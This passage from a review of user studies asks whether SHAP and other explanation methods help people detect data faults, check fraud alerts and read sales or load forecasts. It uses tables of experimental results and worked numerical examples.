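That rate is low for fairly easy conditions. The questions pointed participants to the affected features, for example by asking how age was related to income. The researchers also gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and performance in their case reviews.

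The counts are rough because there were only eleven participants. Kaur and colleagues do not break the counts down by tool, and every participant had a tool, so the results cannot show whether SHAP helped or hindered the search.

### The spike at age 38

To illustrate the missing-value fault, suppose the data cover 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are high earners. There are 250 people aged 38, and 90 of them (36%) are high earners, about the same share as at 37 and 39. If someone then records 250 high earners of other ages as 38, the data will show 500 people of that age, of whom 340 (68%) are high earners.

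A model trained on these records learns that being exactly 38 is a strong sign of a high income. In the dependence plot for age, the dots at 38 lie well above those at 37 and 39. The plot describes the model correctly, but the records are faulty, so the model will overestimate the incomes of people who really are 38.

The spike should look suspicious, because incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39. But people in mid-career often earn more than younger people, so viewers can easily find a reason for the spike. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the dataset, got a result that matched SHAP's for age, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test was not an independent check, because the model had learned from the same data.

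Forecasters can create this fault by filling gaps in a sensor's record with its average. Suppose a thermometer tends to fail in hard frost, when the load is about 58 GW, and the software fills the missing hours with the yearly average of 10°C. When the temperature really is 10°C, the load is about 50 GW. If half of the hours recorded as exactly 10.0°C were actually frosty, the average load for that reading is 54 GW, and the model may forecast too high a load on mild days. The dependence plot would have a spike at 10°C, which an engineer might attribute to people switching on their heating in autumn.

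Many gaps filled with the average temperature would leave no spike in the dependence plot. If the thermometer fails at random times, the average load in the missing hours is close to the yearly average. When load changes roughly in proportion to temperature, this is also about the load at the average temperature, so the filled hours blend in with the real ones. The age fault was visible because it affected only high earners. A smooth dependence plot is therefore weak evidence that the data are sound. Two safer checks are plotting temperature against time, where a filled gap appears as a flat line, and counting how often each exact value occurs.

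### What specialists thought the plots meant

Kaur and colleagues then showed the same models and plots to 197 people with machine-learning experience in an online survey. One axis of every plot showed a score, which was either the SHAP value or the GAM's equivalent. The researchers asked participants to describe what the axes represented and graded the answers for the score axis:

| Description of the score | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Plot of overall importance |
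|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Participants in the last row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. This mistake may be less common with a load forecast, because an engineer who sees −6 GW for a holiday is unlikely to take it for the forecast load. The SHAP values in the income study were in log-odds, which have little everyday meaning. Defining a score is also harder than using it, and some people who failed this question could probably still pick out the most important feature.

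The survey also asked participants how ready the model was for deployment. About two-thirds rated it favourably, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% rated it low, although the model had been trained on decades-old data with planted faults. Most of those who gave high ratings relied more on intuition and past experience than on the explanations. One wrote that the performance figures seemed good and that they would deploy the model and see if it worked.

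For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the local and global explanations so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that many sensed a problem. But their deployment ratings were not significantly lower, and they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. One participant with scrambled SHAP plots still concluded that education, full-time work and marriage explained a high income, which "makes actual sense".

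Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

### SHAP compared with the additive model

In the survey, people who used the GAM answered questions about the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and found the task less demanding. When the feature names were scrambled, GAM users doubted the model more than SHAP users did.

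One reason may be that a GAM's plot for age is a single curve, while the SHAP plot for the LightGBM model is a cloud of dots. However, SHAP took too long to run on the GAM, so the two groups saw different models as well as different explanations. The result adds to the case for simpler models, but it doesn't show that SHAP plots of a GAM would be harder to read than the GAM's own plots.

### Do ready-made plots discourage checking?

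In a follow-up study, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared both tools with ordinary programming. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same income data, again with the age fault and the duplicated education feature. A control group received a tree-based model with no built-in explanation tool. Other groups received SHAP plots, GAM plots or one of two interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

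| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| GAM plots | 44.2% | 3.9 |

The dashboards did no better than the static plots. The researchers conclude that people settle for a "good enough" answer when a plot makes one easy to find.

The study does not cleanly compare having explanations with having none, because the control group could write code to produce explanations and could open hints. For one question, the hint contained a plot that the SHAP and GAM groups saw from the start. The control group opened an average of 3.1 hints, compared with 1.5 in the SHAP group. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people think harder about a plot they had to look for than it is evidence that SHAP values themselves cause mistakes. Participants tended to answer more accurately if they suspected errors in the data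 and less accurately if they were more confident.

Data scientists can also blame SHAP for faults that lie elsewhere. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. The novices often treated the plots as the truth. The experts preferred their own code and hypotheses, and when a plot looked odd because the model had fitted a few unusual records, several of them blamed SHAP. Only two experts correctly separated problems in the data and the model from problems in the tool. Similarly, Baghele's (2021) thesis project at the Dutch bank ING, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, found that unclear plots led people to fall back on intuition and distrust the explanations. An auditor who dismisses a strange plot as a defect of SHAP may ignore the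 best clue to a real fault.

### Information that is present but not noticed

A person can miss a fault because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they overlook the trace. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separated these possibilities by first giving the task to a neural network instead of a person. For the age fault, the simulation has four steps:

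1. Draw a sample of the income data and plant the fault in it with a probability of one half.
2. Train an income model on the sample and calculate SHAP values for a set of records.
3. Repeat this many times, and train the network to decide from the records, predictions and SHAP values whether the fault is present.
4. Test the network on 250 new cases.

If the network learns to detect the fault, its input must contain enough information to do so. The researchers then tested 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each type of explanation. The workers saw scatter plots that combined 1,000 records. They practised on 15 models with feedback, then judged 15 more without it. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

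| Explanation | Network, 1 record | Network, 10 records | Network, 100 records | Network, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Prediction only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A single SHAP explanation reveals little about this fault, because a waterfall plot shows how much age contributed to one prediction but not that the model treats neighbouring ages differently. With 1,000 records, the SHAP values contain enough information for the network to get the answer, yet people were right only 67.4% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the answer in about 35% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

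People did significantly better with SHAP than with predictions alone, but the 27-point difference probably overstates the benefit. The prediction-only group did worse than guessing, perhaps because they picked up a misleading rule during practice. Compared with guessing, the gain from SHAP is about 17 points. Individual scores with SHAP also varied widely, so perhaps only some people learned to recognise the spike.

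The network had a large advantage because it had trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples of one fault. The workers had 15 practice questions. A real auditor usually has none and doesn't know which fault to look for. The network's perfect detection therefore sets an upper limit on what a reader could get from the SHAP values.

The perfect score also depends on the proportion of high earners' ages that are wrong. Chen, Johnson and colleagues noticed that the spike in the original study looked more like the result of changing 30% of these ages than the stated 10%. With 1,000 records, the network made no mistakes when 20% or 30% of the ages were wrong. At 10%, its average accuracy with SHAP fell to 82.3% and varied greatly between training runs.

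SHAP and the GAM were about equally informative for the age fault, but SHAP was more informative for redundant features. When 90% of records contained the same information in two features, the network detected this in 99.7% of cases with SHAP and 71.9% with the GAM. The researchers did not test this fault on people, so it is unclear whether people would benefit from the extra information.

In another of their tests, the SHAP values lacked most of the information needed to answer the question. Workers saw a model's price for a piece of furniture and had to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. They were right 41.4% of the time with SHAP, 48.6% with no explanation and 69.4% with LIME. Even the network reached only 64.9% with SHAP, but 99.7% with LIME. A positive SHAP value for length means that the current length raises the price relative to the base value, but a further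 increase could still lower it. Likewise, an engineer who sees a SHAP value of +4 GW for cold weather cannot work out from it how the forecast would change if tomorrow were two degrees colder, but can find out by running the model again with the new temperature.

### Would domain experts find such faults in a forecasting model?

Most of these participants were modelling specialists, and the rest were online workers. None was checking a forecast in their own field. A grid engineer may know the data much better, and might remember that a thermometer failed in January or recognise 10.0°C as the value the software enters for gaps. But if few specialists could say what a SHAP score means, engineers without that training may find the plots even harder to read.

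The data were also census records, which have no natural order, rather than time series. A sensor gap affects neighbouring hours, but an ordinary dependence plot doesn't show dates. In a model with 24 hourly lags, the same filled-in reading is lag 1 for one forecast, lag 2 for the next and so on. Its effect may be spread over 24 plots for each horizon, with only a small mark in each.

Forecasters have the advantage of soon learning the actual outcome, so they can compare the model's errors at exactly 10.0°C with those at 9.9 and 10.1°C. This would expose the thermometer fault even if nobody had noticed the spike. They could also practise as the online workers did, by comparing plots from a load model trained on clean data with plots from the same model after someone has planted a sensor gap.

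## Analysts deciding whether an alert is correct

When a bank's model flags a payment as probable fraud, an analyst has to decide whether the alert is right. Of the tasks researchers have tested, this is the closest to an engineer's check of one suspicious forecast, because both people have the model's output, the inputs behind it and some knowledge of their own. Unlike the Prescience experiment, the main alert studies include a condition in which people see the prediction without an explanation.

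### Students checking a model's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants in total. In the first, 102 undergraduates reviewed ten people from the census income data whom a model had flagged as high earners. For each person, they used five features and the model's confidence score to decide whether the flag was right, then decided again with a SHAP plot added.

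The students judged alerts correctly in 59% of cases without SHAP and 61% with it. This difference is not significant, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. SHAP also made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

Showing each case twice could hide a benefit of SHAP, because people may stick to their first answer. The second experiment avoided this by showing each participant some cases with SHAP and different cases without it. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, checked predictions of whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics, based on 13 features. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but this estimate is much less precise, with a confidence interval from roughly half to 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer without SHAP. The evidence that SHAP makes little difference therefore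 comes mainly from the first experiment.

SHAP explanations changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who had seen the SHAP value for absences. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of 14 cases. SHAP could similarly help an engineer notice an overlooked input, but the engineer would still have to judge whether the model had used it correctly.

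### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence

After the first experiment, the students described in writing how they had reached their decisions. They took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the alert was correct, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score when an explanation seemed odd. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the predicted chance of a high income, which made no sense to them, so they considered the score too low.

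Analysts can use SHAP to spot false alerts, as many people hope they will, only if those alerts tend to have odd explanations. Often they do not, because a model raises a false alert when a case resembles the true ones. Suppose a customer uses a new card to buy an expensive phone and sends it to an address abroad. The purchase could be fraud or a gift. If the inputs are the same in both cases, so are the score and the SHAP values, and the analyst cannot tell from the explanation which one is fraud.

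Analysts who reject only alerts with odd explanations can still accept most of the false ones. Suppose 50 of 100 alerts are correct, and the explanation looks plausible for 45 of the correct alerts and 40 of the false ones. An alert with a plausible explanation is then correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for all alerts. One with an odd explanation is correct only 33% of the time, so oddness is a useful warning. But an analyst who rejects only the odd ones still accepts 40 of the 50 false alerts, and with more confidence than before.

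The second experiment offers weak evidence of this problem. Weerts and colleagues had first asked 20 other students how they thought each feature should affect the prediction. Participants tended to be less accurate on cases where the SHAP values agreed with these intuitions, whether or not they were shown those values. The result was not significant at the study's strict threshold, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a possible explanation is that the cases that misled the model for plausible reasons also misled people.

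An explanation is more useful if it gives people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used this idea to reanalyse two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive texts, but did not help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, a task in which the explanations added little relevant information to what people already had. In a load forecast, an engineer learns nothing new from "cold weather raises demand", but a large attribution for a temperature of 25°C in January would reveal a broken input.

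Two experiments from 2026 tested other kinds of explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a prediction and then its explanation. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%, when it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw only its predictions. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. That comparison was exploratory, but it gives no reason to think that more convincing explanations lead to better decisions.

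### Professional fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three professional analysts on real payments to an online retailer (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). The retailer's model automatically accepts low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts review those in between. The researchers chose a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

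The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Besides SHAP and LIME, the researchers tested TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models.

| Condition | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Time per decision (seconds) |
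|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

When the analysts saw the model's score without SHAP explanations, they worked faster but were hardly more accurate than guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was uncertain about all of these payments. Adding SHAP recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no extra time, but the analysts were still most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone.

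These differences are uncertain. The loss of accuracy from the score was significant only at a lenient 10% level, and the gain from adding explanations to the score was not significant even at that level.

The methods also gave different reasons for the same scores. On average, only 53% of the six features in a SHAP explanation also appeared in the TreeInterpreter explanation, and 41% appeared in the LIME explanation. An analyst who judges alerts by whether the reasons sound right might therefore accept an alert explained by one method and reject the same alert explained by another.

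### The same analysts in more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same three analysts and the same retailer, but with new payments. They made several changes:

- **Cases:** 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
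- **Decisions:** Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but take ten minutes.
- **Costs:** The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.
- **Placebos:** Two extra conditions showed explanations made of random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

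The cost measure penalizes missed fraud much more than blocked honest payments. Blocking an honest $100 payment costs $80 on average, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, which includes the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers based these values on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts.

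| Condition | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time (seconds) | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
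| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate than with the data alone. Most of the time saved came from passing fewer payments to a senior colleague. Each payment passed on adds 600 seconds, so the fall in their share from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment on average.

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or reduced lost revenue compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real methods. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds per payment. Part of this delay may be due to the order of the explanations. The analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help.

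The explanations did make the analysts more confident. In an earlier version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2023) report that the analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Only the increase with LIME was significant, yet LIME had the highest loss of revenue. The analysts were less confident with the placebos than with real explanations and rated the information much lower. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but this did not lead to better decisions.

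In interviews, the analysts said they used plausibility to decide whether to read the explanations. One considered them more carefully only if they consistently made sense. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. The third double-checked them. The analysts also suggested showing how accurate an explanation had been for past payments, which would give them a better basis for judgment than plausibility.

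### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study cannot isolate the effect of each change, though the published figures help narrow down the causes.

The change in the fraud rate affects how to read accuracy. When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, approving everything is 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts scored in any condition, but it catches no fraud. If the 2021 analysts had caught the same share of fraudulent payments and blocked the same share of legitimate ones at a fraud rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP. All three explanation methods would then have been more accurate than data alone.

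Even after this calculation, the studies still disagree mainly about the score, which reduced accuracy at either fraud rate in the first study and increased it at either rate in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unrealistic number of frauds may have conflicted with the analysts' expectations and made their decisions worse. That is plausible, but the data-only condition had the same proportion of frauds and did much better than the score condition. Chance could also have contributed, since the first study had only 200 payments in each of these conditions.

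Whatever the cause, explanations looked useful in 2021 because analysts did worse with the score alone than without it, and adding explanations appeared to reverse that decline. In the second study, the score alone did not worsen analysts' results, so there was no decline for explanations to reverse.

The score raised accuracy by almost six points, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught hardly any more fraud, so lost revenue, the new cost measure, did not fall significantly. The explanations showed no benefit on either measure. A load forecaster faces a similar choice of measure, because underestimating demand on the coldest evening of the year can cost far more than the same error on a mild night.

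Both studies used only three analysts and only payments the model was unsure about, so they are better evidence about these analysts' work than about experts in general. However, an engineer would also want an explanation mainly for forecasts that are in doubt.

### Choosing between two models

An auditor sometimes has to decide which of two models to trust, rather than whether one prediction is right. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) gave this task to 796 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, along with each model's error and most important features. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The correct choice was the New York model, which was more accurate on new listings from New York.

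Some workers saw SHAP values, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), and a placebo group saw random numbers. The last two columns of the table show the difference between the two models' accuracy scores.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Accuracy gap, 19 features | Accuracy gap, 27 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | not given | not given |
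| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Dinu and colleagues conclude that feature attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions. The clearest harm was with ridge regression on 27 features, where people did much worse than with a placebo of random numbers. SHAP did better than the placebo in both settings, so the study is not evidence that SHAP made decisions worse.

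It is not strong evidence in SHAP's favour either. The SHAP group compared different models with a much larger gap in accuracy, so their choice may have been easier. The placebo group's 60.2% also shows that people could do fairly well without a real explanation. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been correct in six of the ten examples.

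### What reviews of many studies find

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on tests of actual understanding.

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), separates the effect of explanations from that of predictions. It combined 33 experiments in which people chose between two answers. People given a prediction with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people without help, but only 0.09 better than people given the prediction alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first effect would place an average participant above about 70% of the people without help, and the second above about 54% of the people who saw only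 the prediction.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. The average effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05, which was not significant, in those with the lowest. For feature attributions, the group that includes SHAP, the average was 0.11. The meta-analysis excludes experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, so it provides largely separate evidence for the same conclusion. It covers only accuracy, so it would not detect slower decisions like those Amarasinghe and colleagues found.

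Keeping the analyst's judgement separate from the model's may help more than explaining the model's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained AI advice with combining independent judgements by people and AI, and the combined judgements were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while combining independent judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. An engineer could try something similar by writing down their own estimate of tomorrow's load before looking at the model's.

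People may also need to learn when a model's explanations deserve trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, the combination did clearly worse, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also got feedback, it tended to do better, by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

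Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The idea is worth testing in forecasting, where the outcome is usually known within days. Engineers could record whether each explanation made them trust or doubt a forecast, then check those judgements against the actual load.

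## Readers of sales and bicycle-hire forecasts: understanding the model and finding its errors

Many people who use sales or demand forecasts are planners and managers with no training in statistics. Some studies measure whether these readers feel they understand a forecast, others whether they can predict what the model will do, and a few whether they can find its mistakes. Explanations can do well on one measure and badly on another.

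### Sales forecasts: feeling informed and answering questions

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) explained a model that predicts how many deals a Helsinki consultancy closes each month. Its inputs describe sales activity in that month and the previous three, such as the number of client meetings and the hours spent in them. Sixty people recruited around a university each saw ten predictions with the input values for each. Twenty also saw SHAP values for the five most influential features, twenty saw the equivalent from LIME, and twenty saw no explanation.

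After each case, people with explanations answered yes or no when asked whether the explanation had helped them understand the prediction. They said yes in 82 of 200 cases with SHAP and 86 of 200 with LIME. People without explanations, who were asked whether they had understood the prediction, said yes in only 7 of 200 cases. The gap is large, but the two groups answered different questions, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's understanding was correct.

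For the December 2018 prediction, for example, LIME ranked the hours that sales staff spent in meetings that December as the most influential feature, and it strongly lowered the prediction. SHAP ranked November's meetings about top clients first, and all five of its top features raised the prediction. Both results may be correctly calculated, because the two methods define influence differently, but a sales manager could draw opposite lessons from them. Participants found the two methods about equally helpful. They were also not asked whether they had noticed that the model used a leaked input, since December's meeting hours are known only after the month ends.

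In the LIME group, 55% of people said the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions, compared with 32% in the SHAP group. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference is five people. The study did not test whether participants could tell good predictions from bad ones.

In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) asked questions that had correct answers. Their model predicts monthly sales for stores of the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize, and they explained its largest errors, which make up about 4% of predictions. They first tried LIME, but it highlighted similar features for large errors and ordinary predictions. Advertising costs appeared about equally often in both (18.8% and 18.7%). SHAP would probably have the same problem, since its values also describe the prediction, not the error.

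Their own method starts from a prediction that was badly wrong. It replaces the most important features with random values from their usual range, runs the model again, and keeps the versions whose predictions come close enough to the actual sales. The explanation is a table that lists each feature's real value next to its typical range in those versions. In one example, a store's advertising costs were 18,161, and the typical range was 8,290 to 15,322.

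The 75 participants came from the retailer and the University of Amsterdam; 44 saw such tables and 31 saw no explanation. The 44 were right 84% of the time when asked whether a prediction would be a large error, and 75% of the time when asked how the inputs would need to change to avoid one. These scores show that people can read the tables, but not that the tables are better than no explanation, because the control group did not get these questions. People who saw the tables agreed more strongly that they understood why the model makes large errors, but they did not trust the model more and were no more willing to use it.

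A planner could not use these tables to catch a bad forecast in advance, because calculating the ranges requires the actual sales. Even after the sales are known, unusual inputs are a weak sign of error. All five features were out of range for 48% of the large errors and 24% of the ordinary predictions. In 1,000 predictions, this pattern would appear in about 19 of the 40 large errors and 230 of the 960 other predictions, so only about 8% of the predictions with the pattern would be large errors.

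In *TSFeatLIME*, Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2025) explained forecasts of a single series using a simple stand-in model. They asked 160 people, in a treatment and a control group, to predict how the forecasting model's output would change. The explanations were significantly more effective for people without a computer science background. This is encouraging for planners, although people with technical training may have had less to gain. The task measures understanding of the model but not error detection, because someone who could reproduce the model's forecasts perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

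People who know a process well may not use an explanation. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, showed 14 control-room operators in mining and paper pulp production a dashboard with a forecast and the importance of each sensor. They then covered a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the rest of the screen. Across the two plants, only 4 of the 13 operators they counted relied on the explanations. The others used the sensors they watch every day to work out where the process was heading.

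This is a sensible way to predict the process, but it matches the model's forecast only when the model is right. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including wrong forecasts in such tests. The operators did use the importance scores to decide which sensors to look at more closely. Operators at the mine had trouble finding the information they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they normally consult. In an audit, that would be a good reason to check whether the model also lacks those sensors.

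### A bicycle-hire model with visible faults

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave people a deliberately weakened model and tested whether they could outperform it. The model predicts hourly bicycle hires from the weather, time of day, type of day and season. Like the model in the Irish household study, it is an explainable boosting machine, so its plots show the model's own curves, not SHAP values calculated for a black box.

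The researchers trained it on only a random part of the data. Its average error rose from about 80 hires to about 130, and implausible patterns appeared in its curves, such as more hires at high wind speeds. The experiment had four stages:

1. **Introduction.** The 42 participants, who had jobs involving decisions in fields such as marketing and operations, learned to read the plots. The researchers told them that the model was imperfect and that the hire service had had problems with inaccurate predictions.
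2. **Practice.** For 16 cases, they saw the model's prediction and the plots, entered their own prediction and then got feedback on both. The model was accurate in eight cases and poor in the other eight.
3. **Test.** They predicted hires for new but similar cases without feedback, and earned a bonus for accuracy.
4. **Questions.** They answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model uses its features and eight about where it is most wrong.

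| Measure | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the test (hires) | 99.3 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about the model | 48% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where its errors lie | 33% correct | 17% (guessing) |

People reduced the model's error by 18%, which is good evidence that they can improve a flawed forecast under these conditions. But every participant saw the plots, so we can't tell whether the plots helped. The warning and the feedback might have been enough without them. People can also beat a model without understanding it, by combining its prediction with their own guess. Suppose 400 bicycles are hired, the model predicts 550 and a person would have guessed 300. The average is 425, which is closer to 400 than either prediction.

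The answers about errors suggest that people learned fairly little about where the model goes wrong, even though they knew it had faults and spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 33% means they knew the answer to about one question in five.

The model was also wrong unusually often, so being suspicious of it helped. If a planner's model is nearly always right, habitually adjusting its forecasts could make them worse. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study with a more realistic error rate that will vary the plots, the assistance and the feedback separately.

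An auditor who noticed the strange wind curve could improve accuracy more by asking for more training data than by adjusting the forecasts by hand. The model trained on all the data had an average error of about 80, compared with 99 for the participants, although the two figures come from different sets of cases.

During practice, one group could ask questions of a chat assistant, a language model with access to the forecasting model. The other group had written questions and answers about how to read the plots. The researchers expected the chat group to do better, but the groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for the other group, and 34% of the questions about errors, compared with 31%. Its predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 100.7 compared with 97.9. Neither group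 used its help much. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result, but with 42 people, a moderate benefit or harm from chat is still possible.

### Heatmaps that highlight the wrong part of a series

Unlike the bicycle plots, an explanation of a black box may be partly wrong, and its readers usually cannot check it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters by testing 200 people with explanations that were wrong by a known amount.

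Participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), which was hard to spot among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. The researchers moved the highlight sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part, and each person saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 more trials without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

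Suppose a load-forecasting model relies on yesterday's load from 4 to 8 p.m., but the heatmap highlights 5 to 9 p.m. The heatmap covers three of the four hours the model relies on, so the explanation is 75% correct by this measure.

| Heatmap correctness | AI's answer predicted correctly | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
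| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in participants' performance when heatmap correctness fell from 100% to 85% may be due to chance, but the drops at 70% and 55% are clear. A heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless for this task, and no participant at the two lowest levels of correctness predicted more than 75% of the answers. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern.

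People's ratings of their understanding were a poor guide to whether the explanations were faulty. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. 40% still agreed at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although these groups did little better than guessing. People who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, but most of the correlations were close to zero at the other levels. This is a further reason not to read much into the yes-or-no answers in the sales study by Saluja and colleagues.

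The task was classification, not forecasting, and the curves had no real-world meaning, so participants could not use domain knowledge. An engineer who knows that demand peaks in the early evening might disregard a highlight that is an hour late, or invent a reason for it. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment did not test whether people can find a model's errors.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

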